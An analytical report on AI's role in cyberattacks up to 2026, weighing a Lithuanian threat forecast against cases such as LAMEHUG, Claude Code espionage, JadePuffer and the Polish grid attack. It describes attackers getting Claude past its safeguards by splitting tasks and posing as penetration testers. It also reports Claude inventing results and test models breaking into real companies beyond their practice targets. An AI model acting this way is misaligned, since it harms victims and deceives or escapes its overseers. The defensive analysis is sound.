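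Google found that flaws discovered by AI tend to be more serious than others. Half of them let an attacker run commands on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws, and 58% were rated medium risk, compared with 28%. But only about 3% of each group was rated above medium, so AI-found flaws were no more likely than others to be in the high-risk group where exploitation grew most. Google's researchers think the overall difference is largely because research programmes direct AI tools at important infrastructure.

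VulnCheck's data do not support Markovic's headline, which calls AI-found flaws the ones attackers want. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with the help of AI and found evidence of exploitation for 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for all flaws. Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

Garrity is especially sceptical about Project Glasswing. The AI company Anthropic announced the project in April 2026 and warned that AI-assisted discovery could help attackers hijack and disrupt systems. Anthropic said its model Claude had produced 23,019 findings. Garrity could trace 126 published CVE numbers to them, with one confirmed case of exploitation, and concluded that the evidence so far did not justify the hype.

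His figures are useful, but they don't measure how well the model finds flaws. His count omits flaws that stay private until the maker repairs them, and attackers cannot learn about those flaws from an announcement. A low rate of exploitation may even mean the project is working. Google also warns that public records miss many AI-found flaws, because CVE entries have no standard label for them and cloud providers often repair their own services without requesting a CVE number.

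In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computer systems, and the criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google had high confidence that a model had helped discover the flaw and write the exploit. The code contained an invented severity score and was formatted like a textbook example.

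These clues are strong evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. The attackers made mistakes that probably interfered with their use of the exploit, and Google told the software's maker, which released a patch. The case shows that AI can help criminals exploit a flaw before it is disclosed, but one case cannot explain a rise of three zero-days a month.

### How much of the change is due to AI?

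AI, more disclosures and better detection would all produce more reports of early exploitation. The number of published flaws was growing long before AI could find many of them. Greig reports that submissions to the US government's vulnerability database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. AI-assisted discovery probably explains part of the steeper rise that followed, but how much is unclear. Garrity could link 1,061 flaws to AI, equal to about 3% of those published in the first half of 2026, but this is certainly an undercount.

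AI-related programs also add to the total because they have flaws of their own. Google counted more than 1,500 such flaws disclosed in 2026, half of them in tools for building and coordinating AI agents. Attackers have exploited some of these to steal passwords, although flaws in AI-related programs are a small part of the overall increase.

Detection has improved too. In October 2025 VulnCheck began to include attacks on its own decoys, real machines that it leaves vulnerable on purpose. The decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws it added in the first half of 2026. A decoy can reveal an attack that victims would have noticed weeks later or not at all, which will make exploitation look faster even if attackers are no faster than before.

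A rough calculation gives an idea of how much is left for AI to explain. In 2025, an average of 40 flaws per half-year came under attack between 1 and 31 days after publication. The number of published flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. If early exploitation had grown at the same rate, it would have reached 58:

40 × 1.45 = 58

The actual number was 75. The other 17 could be due to AI, better detection or chance. That remainder would be larger if many of the additional flaws were minor ones that attackers would have ignored.

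Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Verizon found attackers using AI to identify vulnerabilities and develop malware, among many other tasks. Verizon's researchers concluded that AI had so far mainly automated and scaled up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. In the clearest example of speed from Google's 2026 research, attackers' AI agents broke into a cloud system and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, as Woollacott (2026) describes in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. That time covers the whole operation, not the gap between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation.

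## Can AI carry out an attack with little human help?

In their outlook for 2026, the CTAC analysts predicted that autonomous AI malware would make a "grand debut". The National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania describes this as malware containing an AI agent, which could make its own decisions on an infected machine, adapt how it communicates with the attacker's server and steal data more efficiently. The analysts also said that at least one large incident involving "AI-assisted or agent-based malware" could occur during the year.

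The analysts added, however, that such malware would probably need more computing power than ordinary malware. This could slow the infected machine and leave traces, so the malware would be hard to hide.

By December 2026, AI agents had done most of the work in several real intrusions. But the attackers still chose the targets, and the agents mostly controlled ordinary hacking tools from other computers instead of travelling inside malware. The analysts had described a different form of autonomous attack.

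### Three ways to divide the work

An attacker with an AI assistant makes every decision himself. He asks the model how to search a particular kind of database, runs the code it gives him, and pastes in the error message if the code fails. The model saves him time, but the attack progresses only while he is working.

Ordinary malware contains commands that its developer wrote in advance. A newer kind contains a request instead, perhaps for commands that list the documents on a Windows computer. The malware sends the request to an AI model and runs whatever comes back. The developer still sets the goal and the order of the steps, and the model only fills in the details. Since the commands can vary each time, security software that looks for a known sequence may miss them.

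An AI agent given a goal runs a tool, reads the result, chooses the next action and repeats this until it succeeds or gets stuck. In larger systems, one agent splits the job into parts and assigns them to other agents that work at the same time.

| Method | Who chooses the next step | What the model does | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with an AI assistant | The attacker | Gives advice and writes code | Makes every decision and takes most actions |
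| Malware that queries a model | The malware's author, in advance | Supplies commands for planned steps | Writes and delivers the malware, then uses what it steals |
| Agent-run intrusion | Mostly the agent | Plans and carries out most of the break-in | Picks targets, sets up the agent, approves some steps, makes use of the results |

Computer worms have carried out attacks without human direction or AI since the 1980s, spreading from one machine to the next. Unlike a worm, an AI agent can respond to situations its developer did not foresee, for example by reading an unfamiliar error message and trying something else.

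### Malware that queries a model

In July 2025 Ukraine's CERT-UA described LAMEHUG, a program that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. It sent requests through the model-hosting site Hugging Face to Qwen, an open model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen returned commands that collected information about the computer and copied documents. CERT-UA linked the program with moderate confidence to APT28, a group associated with Russian military intelligence. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, also attributed it to APT28.

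Two organisations investigated LAMEHUG separately, so it is better confirmed than most cases of AI use in attacks. Neither quantified the harm. The model also seems to have contributed little, because a competent programmer could have written the commands it generated in advance.

PromptLock attracted more attention but harmed nobody. The Slovak security company ESET found it in August 2025 and announced it as the first known ransomware powered by AI. PromptLock used an open model from OpenAI to write scripts that searched, copied and encrypted files. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own prototype, built to study whether such an attack was possible. PromptLock may be the reason the CTAC analysts dated the first malware of this kind to August.

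In November 2025, Google's threat researchers announced that attackers were deploying such malware. On the same day, Joyce (2025) wrote in Google's *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that attackers were "experimenting" with it. Both descriptions fit, since LAMEHUG had real targets and PromptLock did not.

In later examples, the model did more. In February 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group described HONESTCUE, which requests program code from a model. In May the group described PROMPTSPY, which comes closest to the malware CTAC predicted because a model interprets the state of the infected system and generates commands to suit it. But a new capability in a malicious program is little indication of how many victims it had.

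### Does AI malware need more computing power?

CTAC's caveat is right about malware that carries its own model. A capable model takes up many gigabytes and keeps a processor busy, which the owner of an office laptop might well notice. LAMEHUG avoided this by using a model on someone else's servers, so the infected computer only had to send a short request and run the commands it got back.

Malware that gets its commands from an AI model needs an internet connection to the model, so defenders can look for unexpected traffic to an AI service. The service can also close the account behind the requests, and the malware then receives no more commands.

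In 2026 some attackers got around both problems by using their victims' AI services. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, the group that claimed the Salesforce thefts, stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The victim paid for the computing, and the requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a group with suspected links to China also appeared to be running open models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company could monitor its requests.

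The other half of the caveat, that AI leaves traces, has better support. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, based on Unit 42's investigation of an intrusion run by agents, lists clues such as structured text files that the agents used to pass information to one another. Defenders could also watch for bursts of requests and many simultaneous logins. These traces come from how agents work and have little to do with computing load.

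### Extortion with a coding agent

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first widely reported case of a criminal using an AI agent to carry out much of an operation. The attacker used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Particle News reports that he automated reconnaissance, password collection and data theft. Claude also analysed the victims' stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000.

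This was closer to a person working with AI than to an autonomous attack. Anthropic later wrote that the attacker had begun with compromised VPNs (remote-access connections into a company's network) and that humans were still very much directing the work. This account depends on Anthropic's own records. The documented harm is the thefts and demands, and the size of the demands does not show what anyone paid.

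### The espionage campaign of 2025

Three months later the company reported a more autonomous operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and closed the group's accounts over the following ten days.

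The attackers chose the targets and built a system that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks. Claude received these tasks separately, and each looked harmless. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. The attackers approved the important transitions, such as moving from looking for a weakness to using it.

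Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In its shorter account of the case, Anthropic put the human part at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. It did not explain how it measured the percentages, but two examples in the full report give an idea of the time involved. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes on review. If the short times belong together, and so do the long ones, the human share was:

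2 ÷ (60 + 2) = 3%

10 ÷ (240 + 10) = 4%

In the other example, the theft of a database, the same calculation gives 4 to 5%. These shares are lower than the 10 to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people, probably because they leave out the work of choosing targets and starting each campaign. Time is also a poor measure of importance, because a person can make the most important decision, which ministry to attack, in five minutes.

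Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions" among the roughly 30 targets, though it says the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its claims.

Such errors matter because an intrusion has many steps that depend on one another. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and needs 20 steps:

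0.95²⁰ = 36%

It would then succeed in about one attempt out of three. If it can recognise a failed step and try again once, with the same chance of success, each step works 99.75% of the time:

0.9975²⁰ = 95%

The steps of a real attack vary in difficulty and depend on one another, but the example shows why an agent that tests its own results can be far more dangerous than one that is only slightly more accurate. A password is easy to test by trying to log in, but it is harder to check whether a stolen document contains a secret. In a 2026 case, a Russian-speaking criminal had his system check again that each finding gave working access before adding it to a report.

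Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing the espionage report without technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Without these, other companies could not search their own records for the same intruders, and outsiders could not check the attribution to China or the division of work between the AI and humans. Anthropic had less to publish than usual because the attackers relied mostly on freely available security tools and wrote little malware of their own, but server addresses would still have helped. The company also corrected its shorter account a day after publication, changing its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second to thousands in total at the peak, often several per second.

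Anthropic could see the instructions and the model's actions directly, which is better evidence of AI use than investigators normally get from a victim's computers, so the critics' complaint does not make the case doubtful. The evidence of harm is weaker, because the company did not name the victims or say how much data they lost.

### Criminal intrusions in 2026

A day after NKSC publicised CTAC's forecasts, The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) reported that the security company Sysdig had found a ransomware attack that an AI agent ran in late June.

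Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer. The agent got in through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The flaw let anyone run code on the server without logging in. The agent then stole login details, moved to other systems, encrypted a production database and left a ransom note. Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026) reports Sysdig's claim that nobody directed the individual steps once the attack had begun.

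Calling the attack "fully autonomous" overstates it. CyberScoop reported that the agent did not accomplish every step, and ITPro reported that the operation still needed a human in the loop. The accounts are consistent if a person prepared the attack and the agent then ran the intrusion. All of them depend on Sysdig, which sells cloud security. The Next Web also reported that the agent had effectively wiped the database and that the victim could never satisfy the ransom note. This is serious for the victim, but it also hurts the criminal's business, because victims have no reason to pay for data that is gone.

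In an earlier case, in early 2026, an AI-powered bot called hackerbot-claw attacked the automated processes that programmers use to test and publish code on GitHub. Resilient Cyber (2026), a security newsletter, reports that the bot exploited projects belonging to Microsoft, DataDog and Aqua Security, stole access tokens, which let programs use an account without a password, and took over the project page of Trivy, a popular security scanner. The newsletter does not establish how much human direction the bot received.

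The six-hour theft of login details is good evidence of speed, since Mandiant itself traced the attack, but reporters disagree about what the agents did. Woollacott wrote that the attackers used the agents to break into the cloud system. According to SiliconANGLE, the attacker broke in first and then built the agent system from a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned for targets, collected thousands of login details, solved technical problems and changed internet addresses without an operator. If SiliconANGLE's order of events is right, the case does not show that an agent could break in by itself.

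Unit 42 helped respond to another intrusion, in which agents moved through a company's network in under ten hours. It estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks. The agents got in through a public programming interface, searched the company's code for passwords and took control of the system that stored its most important secrets. They tried to hide backdoors in the files that configure the company's cloud systems, but a rule that blocked unapproved changes to those files stopped them. The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page report on the company's security weaknesses.

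Unit 42 found the AI agents' working files and also found scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. During ransom negotiations, the attacker said he had used leading AI models. He had a reason to exaggerate, because a frightened victim may pay more, but the files support his claim. Unit 42 describes the incident as a ransomware attack but does not name the company or give its losses. It attributes the attacker's success to efficiency, not to a new flaw or exceptional skill, and says that he set the goals and made the important decisions.

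### Larger operations

The cases Anthropic published in September 2026 caused more documented harm. They date from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company stresses that they are its most notable cases, not typical misuse. Attackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, so these intrusions do not show the limit of what current AI can do.

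One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of this work. In other attacks, the affiliates used a single stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

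The affiliates still tricked people by phone, as in the Salesforce thefts, and by phishing. But most of their intrusions started with stolen login details, many of which they found through automated searches of apps and public code. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search for passwords and keys that developers had left in them. Agents are well suited to this work because they can quickly test what each key opens, even in systems the attacker does not understand.

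A Russian-linked espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the program until it went undetected. This removes some of the traces that CTAC expected to give AI malware away, although the model ran on the attackers' side and the malware itself did not need to contain AI.

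The attackers stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took mail from at least eight other organisations. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

Anthropic says its attribution agrees with public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. In July 2026 Microsoft had already described how the attackers used hotel wifi to steal data and deliver malware, which partly confirms the methods. Unlike in 2025, Anthropic published technical indicators for several cases, so other investigators can look for the same activity. Anthropic is still the only source for the number of organisations that lost data and the share of work done by AI.

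Anthropic concluded that people often oversaw the attacks rather than carrying them out directly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In the attacks Anthropic describes, humans set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. They also needed accounts, servers and a way to turn stolen data into money or intelligence. Another group, with suspected links to China, used Gemini to design a system for automated break-ins, but SiliconANGLE reports that the group never got beyond trying to build it.

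### Break-ins without a criminal

The clearest evidence that AI agents can break into real companies that no one chose as targets comes from accidents. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which it called a "significant security incident" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then searched the records of its own safety tests in July 2026 and found three cases in which Claude models that were supposed to attack practice software had gone onto the internet and broken into real companies.

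Neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed the intrusions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic did not identify the companies, so outsiders cannot assess the harm. The disclosure is still fairly credible because it embarrassed Anthropic. The goal of breaking in came from people, who had told the models to attack something. But the mistake about the target, and the delay in finding it, show that an intrusion can succeed without a person supervising it.

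Three months later Anthropic was the target. Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had found a way into the company's business systems in under 12 hours. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on The Washington Post, reports that Cathedral's founders had worked for DOGE, the US government cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, which Anthropic used for internal chat.

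Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a limited amount of information from its sales, personnel and IT systems. The exposed data included some customers' contact and account details, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company blocked the access that day. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws and said Cathedral had exaggerated what they meant for national security. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules under which it pays researchers to report flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

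Both companies agree that the intrusion happened, so it is better confirmed than most of the criminal cases, but how autonomously the agents acted is less certain. Anthropic could confirm what the intruders reached, but it might not be able to tell from its records how much Cathedral's staff had helped the agents. The 12 hours cover only the time the agents took to find a way in, which is one part of an attack. Cathedral also had an interest in making the demonstration of its product look dramatic, and Anthropic had an interest in making the incident look small.

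The researchers reported what they found, but a criminal could have used the same route. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, told The Washington Post that connecting outside applications to company systems was already a huge problem for everyone. In the Salesforce thefts, the attackers exploited such connections without using any agents.

### Did the forecasts come true?

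The forecast of autonomous AI malware only partly came true. PROMPTSPY uses a model to assess the situation and choose commands, as the analysts predicted. But the intrusions that did the most documented damage in 2026 did not depend on an agent inside the malware. An attacker has little reason to put one there if an agent on another computer can control the victim's systems through stolen accounts. That agent can use a larger model, and the attacker can correct it when it makes a mistake.

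The predicted large incident has occurred if "AI-assisted or agent-based malware" includes malware that agents helped build. Agents repeatedly rebuilt the malware used in the Russian-linked espionage operation, which stole 300,000 identity records. No incident of similar size is known in which an agent inside the malware did the damage. JadePuffer's agent ran much of an extortion attack, but the documented damage was to a single production database.

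The wording made this forecast easy to fulfil. The analysts wrote only that an incident "could" emerge, and they did not define how large it had to be. Programmers also now use AI for so much of their work that almost any new malware might qualify as AI-assisted. A stricter forecast, that agents would carry out most of an intrusion against many organisations at once, would have described 2026 better, although Anthropic had already reported such a campaign in November 2025.

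SiliconANGLE reports that Google's threat researchers had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets by the time of their September report, which covers April to June. OffSeq (2026), in a machine-generated summary of the same research, limits this finding to autonomous systems that both discover and exploit zero-days. The narrower version is easier to reconcile with the six-hour theft, in which agents worked for long stretches without an operator, and with JadePuffer, whose agent entered through a known flaw.

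## Who gains more from AI, criminal groups or state-backed actors?

The NKSC director said AI lets both criminal groups and state-backed actors mount more complex attacks on a larger scale. Scale is the number of people or organisations an attacker can reach in a given time, and complexity is the number of different techniques that have to work together. The two need separate tests because a million identical phishing emails are a large but simple attack, while a break-in at a single power plant can be small and very complex.

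Whether AI helps depends on what was holding the attacker back. A small gang has too few people, a fraudster abroad may not know Lithuanian, and a novice lacks skill. Intelligence services usually have skilled staff and linguists already, so AI mostly saves them time. On the evidence up to late 2026, criminals who were already skilled have probably gained the most, and AI has increased the scale of their attacks more than the complexity.

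Attacks can also grow in scale without AI. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) compares attacks on EU targets in 2024 and 2025, using a public database of politically relevant cyber incidents. The number of operations fell from 211 to 179, but the number of targets affected rose from 357 to 388, which raised the average from 1.7 to 2.2 targets per operation. The researchers link this to attacks on suppliers that serve many organisations. The attacks also became slightly less severe on average, judged by how long they disrupted services and how sensitive the stolen data was.

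### AI models sold for crime

The makers of chatbots such as WormGPT and KawaiiGPT advertise them as free of ethical limits. A seller can build one by training an open model further on phishing templates and malicious code, or can resell access to an ordinary chatbot with hidden instructions that get around its safeguards. Customers can't easily tell which they have bought.

The original WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J 6B, an open model that is tiny by current standards. WormGPT's maker charged tens to hundreds of euros a month and closed the service in 2023, blaming bad publicity. WormGPT 4 went on sale around 27 September 2025 for $50 a month or $220 for life, according to Unit 42. KawaiiGPT is free, and Unit 42 often had it running in less than five minutes.

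In Unit 42's tests, WormGPT 4 wrote a working program that encrypts PDF files, and KawaiiGPT wrote one that logs in to other machines on a network. KawaiiGPT's program needs a valid login, so a criminal would still have to steal one. Unit 42 described that program as rudimentary and not hugely novel. It still concluded that such tools let novices mount operations that used to require knowledgeable hackers, but its tests did not show this.

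For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched hacking and cybercrime forums for discussions related to AI. They found 97,895 that began between November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 closely. Many users asked for free access to criminal models or speculated about them. The researchers found no significant evidence that novices had learned to hack with these models or used them to produce working tools.

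The apparent developers of one much-publicised product agreed, writing that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get the same or better results by tricking ChatGPT. Interest in such products has declined since early 2024, and most discussion has moved to ways around the safeguards of ordinary chatbots. From late 2024, users complained that these tricks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues regard this as good evidence that safeguards slow novices down.

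Novices gain so little mainly because they could already buy what they lacked. Criminals have long sold attacks to one another as services, with tools and customer support, and they share older scripts for free. Someone who can copy a tested script has little use for a chatbot that writes a worse one, especially if they can't tell why the new code fails. Experienced programmers can work out why it fails, and they reported saving time on routine coding.

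AI had its largest effect on bulk work, such as running fake social media accounts, filling websites with text to attract search traffic, and romance scams. These schemes need labour and fluent writing more than technical skill. For ordinary criminals, the forum evidence supports the director's claim about scale but not his claim about complexity.

Hughes and colleagues accept that a criminal who had found a profitable method would have good reason to keep quiet about it, but argue that people who sell criminal tools would have advertised any real breakthrough. Their study also leaves out organised crime groups and states, and most of the discussions they analysed closely date from before 2026. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who used agents to collect logins from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours differ from forum novices. Their case fits the finding that AI favours skilled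 criminals, but AI did far more for them than save a little coding time.

### Why extortion moved to cloud data

Traditional ransomware takes a lot of work. The attacker has to spread through a network, find the backups and lock enough machines to stop the business, and a company with good backups may still refuse to pay. Customer records in a SaaS system are an easier target. One account may be able to read all of them, the system has its own export function, and backups don't stop the attacker from publishing the records.

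The attackers needed little to carry out the Salesforce thefts of 2025. A caller directed an employee to the page where Salesforce customers connect new applications and gave him a code to enter. Entering the code connected a doctored copy of Salesforce's own tool for moving data, and the criminals then used the employee's access to export the records.

In the CTAC report, the National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania names Air France-KLM and Google among the victims of these calls. Rottinger and colleagues attribute breaches at the same companies to a different method that required no phone calls, in which attackers misused access tokens belonging to Drift, a sales application made by Salesloft. CTAC may have merged two campaigns, or criminals may have breached the same companies twice, but AI has no role in either account.

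The thefts were so large mainly because one approval opened a whole customer database, though an AI system that made the calls itself could have reached more employees. Breaching a single supplier can likewise expose the data of many organisations. In August 2025, attackers broke into Miljödata, which provides systems to Swedish municipalities, affecting about 200 municipalities and regions. The attackers demanded 1.5 bitcoins, roughly €135,000, and the data of 1.5 million Swedes later leaked. AI can make such thefts faster, as the later ShinyHunters cases show, but criminals were already stealing data on this scale with simple methods.

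### North Korea's false employers and employees

North Korean groups exploit hiring in two ways. In Operation DreamJob, which the CTAC analysts attribute to the state-backed Lazarus Group, attackers pose as recruiters and send a file that supposedly describes an attractive position but installs malware when opened. In Europe the campaign targeted drone makers, because North Korea wanted information about the models Ukraine uses in the war. In the IT-worker scheme, North Koreans pose as foreign programmers, win remote jobs and send their wages to the regime.

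Someone who takes a job under a false identity has to deceive colleagues every day, whereas a phishing email only has to deceive someone once. The false employee needs a credible CV, has to pass an interview, and must then write to colleagues in a language and style that fit his invented past. A language model can do much of that writing and some of the programming. One person could therefore maintain more false identities, and people with poor English could take part, which would lead to more fraud of a familiar kind.

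The published evidence for this argument is limited. CTAC doesn't say how many workers or jobs were involved, or how many of the workers used AI. The North Korean group's use of Gemini to write work-related excuses in Spanish is a real but small example of the same skill.

North Korea's technical use of AI is better documented. In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive AI prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test published exploits. Google judged that managing so many exploits would have been impractical without AI. This is one of the clearest cases of a state-backed group using AI to replace human labour. Google did not say how many victims the group attacked with the results.

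### Russia, China and Iran

Lithuania's intelligence services make a stronger claim than CTAC does. In the foreword to their joint annual report, *National Threat Assessment 2026*, the military intelligence service (AOTD) and the State Security Department (VSD) report "a novel trend" of attackers using AI tools in complex attacks on crucial Lithuanian institutions. The assessment uses information available before 6 February 2026.

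That would support the director's claim about complexity, but the chapter on cyber security names no Lithuanian institution, attacker or date. It describes three disruptive attacks from 2025, on Slovakia's land registry, airport check-in software and Polish energy companies, and does not mention AI in any of them. The services may have good reasons for withholding details, but outsiders cannot check the claim or tell what "complex" means.

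The chapter describes only one case of AI use, the LAMEHUG malware that Ukraine's response team found. AOTD and VSD add that AI has "very likely" changed other attacks by hostile states. Their table of probability terms defines "likely" as 55–70% and "highly likely" as 75–90% but does not include "very likely", so it is unclear how confident they are.

AOTD and VSD also say that AI shortens the time between stealing information and using it, which could help a hostile government prepare for a political decision it dislikes. This matters more to spies than to most criminals. A service that steals thousands of mailboxes has to find the few useful messages, and even a large service has too few people to read everything. Sorting stolen data may therefore be one of the most valuable uses of AI for a state. Claude did this for the suspected Chinese group in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case.

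Google found two more malicious programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in Russia-linked attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Both contain harmless filler code written by AI, which seems meant to make the programs look innocent. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving status 32 times. In CANFAIL, the model left comments identifying unused code, making the filler easier for investigators to spot. A programmer could have written such filler by hand, so AI saved the attackers some time but did not give them a new skill.

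Chinese groups used AI for more demanding technical work. One had Gemini act as a security expert and look for flaws in router software. Another, APT27, used Gemini to speed up work on a program that probably manages a network of relay devices, which hide where an attack comes from. A suspected Chinese attacker also used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity company. The agents switched between scanning tools on their own and checked the weaknesses they found. This is better evidence of greater complexity than anything CTAC describes, because the attacker used AI to coordinate several techniques. Google did not report whether the attacker got in.

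Iran's use of AI is the least well documented. Google's May 2026 article mentions Iranian actors among the producers of political propaganda but describes no Iranian break-in that involved AI. A summary of the Google Threat Intelligence Group's findings from February lists Iran among the countries whose groups use AI throughout their attacks, but it gives no Iranian example either. These sources, along with ENISA's remark that Iranian groups used chatbots for research, show that Iranian groups use AI but not how much it helps them.

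### Did the attack on Poland's power grid need AI?

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers tried to sabotage Polish energy facilities at once. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national response teams, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

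The attackers got into the farms through firewalls that accepted logins from the internet without a second proof of identity. Operators in the industry often reuse passwords, so one stolen login may have given them access to several farms. Many of the control devices behind the firewalls still had their factory passwords. The attackers damaged these devices, and the grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity.

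Part of the sabotage was automated, but the automation looks like a simple script rather than AI. The attackers damaged devices in the order of their network addresses and did not continue to the next address when an attempt failed, whereas an AI agent would probably have tried something else.

At the heating plant, the intruders stole sensitive information over several months, then tried to destroy the data on the plant's computers, but security software blocked the attempt. The program they used, DynoWiper, contains a misspelt folder name, and CERT Polska does not suggest that AI helped to write it.

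CERT Polska believes that a language model probably wrote most of LazyWiper, the script that destroyed files at the manufacturing company. The script overwrites about two thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but does it so inefficiently that overwriting the whole file would have been faster. It also contains comments that make no sense. The attackers already had DynoWiper for the same purpose, so they did not need a model. Using one may have given them some anonymity, because CERT Polska found nothing distinctive in the script that could help identify who made it.

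The most complex part of the campaign became public only in August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed that attackers had also shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. Staff reacted quickly, and nobody lost heating. The attackers got in through a private mobile network, a closed network for equipment with SIM cards. Its settings let any device contact any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route and needed more than three months to reconstruct this one. Its announcement does not mention AI. The attackers seem to have relied on patience and a good knowledge of industrial equipment.

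CTAC's attribution of the attack was out of date when NKSC publicised the report. CTAC had named Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, with medium confidence, because DynoWiper resembled one of the group's earlier programs. Two security companies, ESET and Dragos, had also named Sandworm, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. But CERT Polska found the resemblance too weak and matched the attackers' servers and routers to a different group, which the FBI had connected to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*.

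On 13 July 2026, eleven days after NKSC publicised the CTAC report, Britain and the EU formally blamed Center 16. The French Foreign Ministry repeated the accusation in its *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France*. Outsiders can't check the intelligence behind these statements, but the statements agree with the technical evidence. The Kremlin denies carrying out offensive cyber operations.

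Two other claims about the attack need correcting. CTAC calls it the first reported case of a state-backed group attacking an allied neighbour of Ukraine, but CERT Polska says Sandworm had already used ransomware against organisations in Poland. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says 500,000 people could have lost electricity, which is probably a mix-up between heat and electricity. The number matches the heating plant's customers, and CERT Polska found that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the power system.

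On the day of the sanctions, the United States and a dozen allies warned that Center 16 operators were scanning the internet for devices with default or weak passwords, The Record reports. As long as such devices are common, a state can carry out sabotage without AI.

### Why DDoS groups need little AI

NoName057(16), which CTAC ranks as the most active hacktivist group of 2025, is limited by how much traffic its volunteers can send and how well its victims filter it. A language model does not add machines or bandwidth. It could help make the traffic look as if it came from real visitors, but CTAC describes no such case.

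Choosing targets takes little effort too. CTAC found that the group could shift its attention to a country less than a day after that country announced support for Ukraine. Somebody only has to follow the news and change the list of websites that the volunteers' software attacks. This fast reaction is unrelated to the speed that the NKSC director attributed to AI.

Rottinger and colleagues found that only a few of NoName057(16)'s attacks caused long outages. But a large attack can still be disruptive. In late December 2025, during the busiest season for the French postal company La Poste, a flood of traffic made its websites, parcel tracking and online banking intermittently unavailable. The attackers did not reach its data or core systems.

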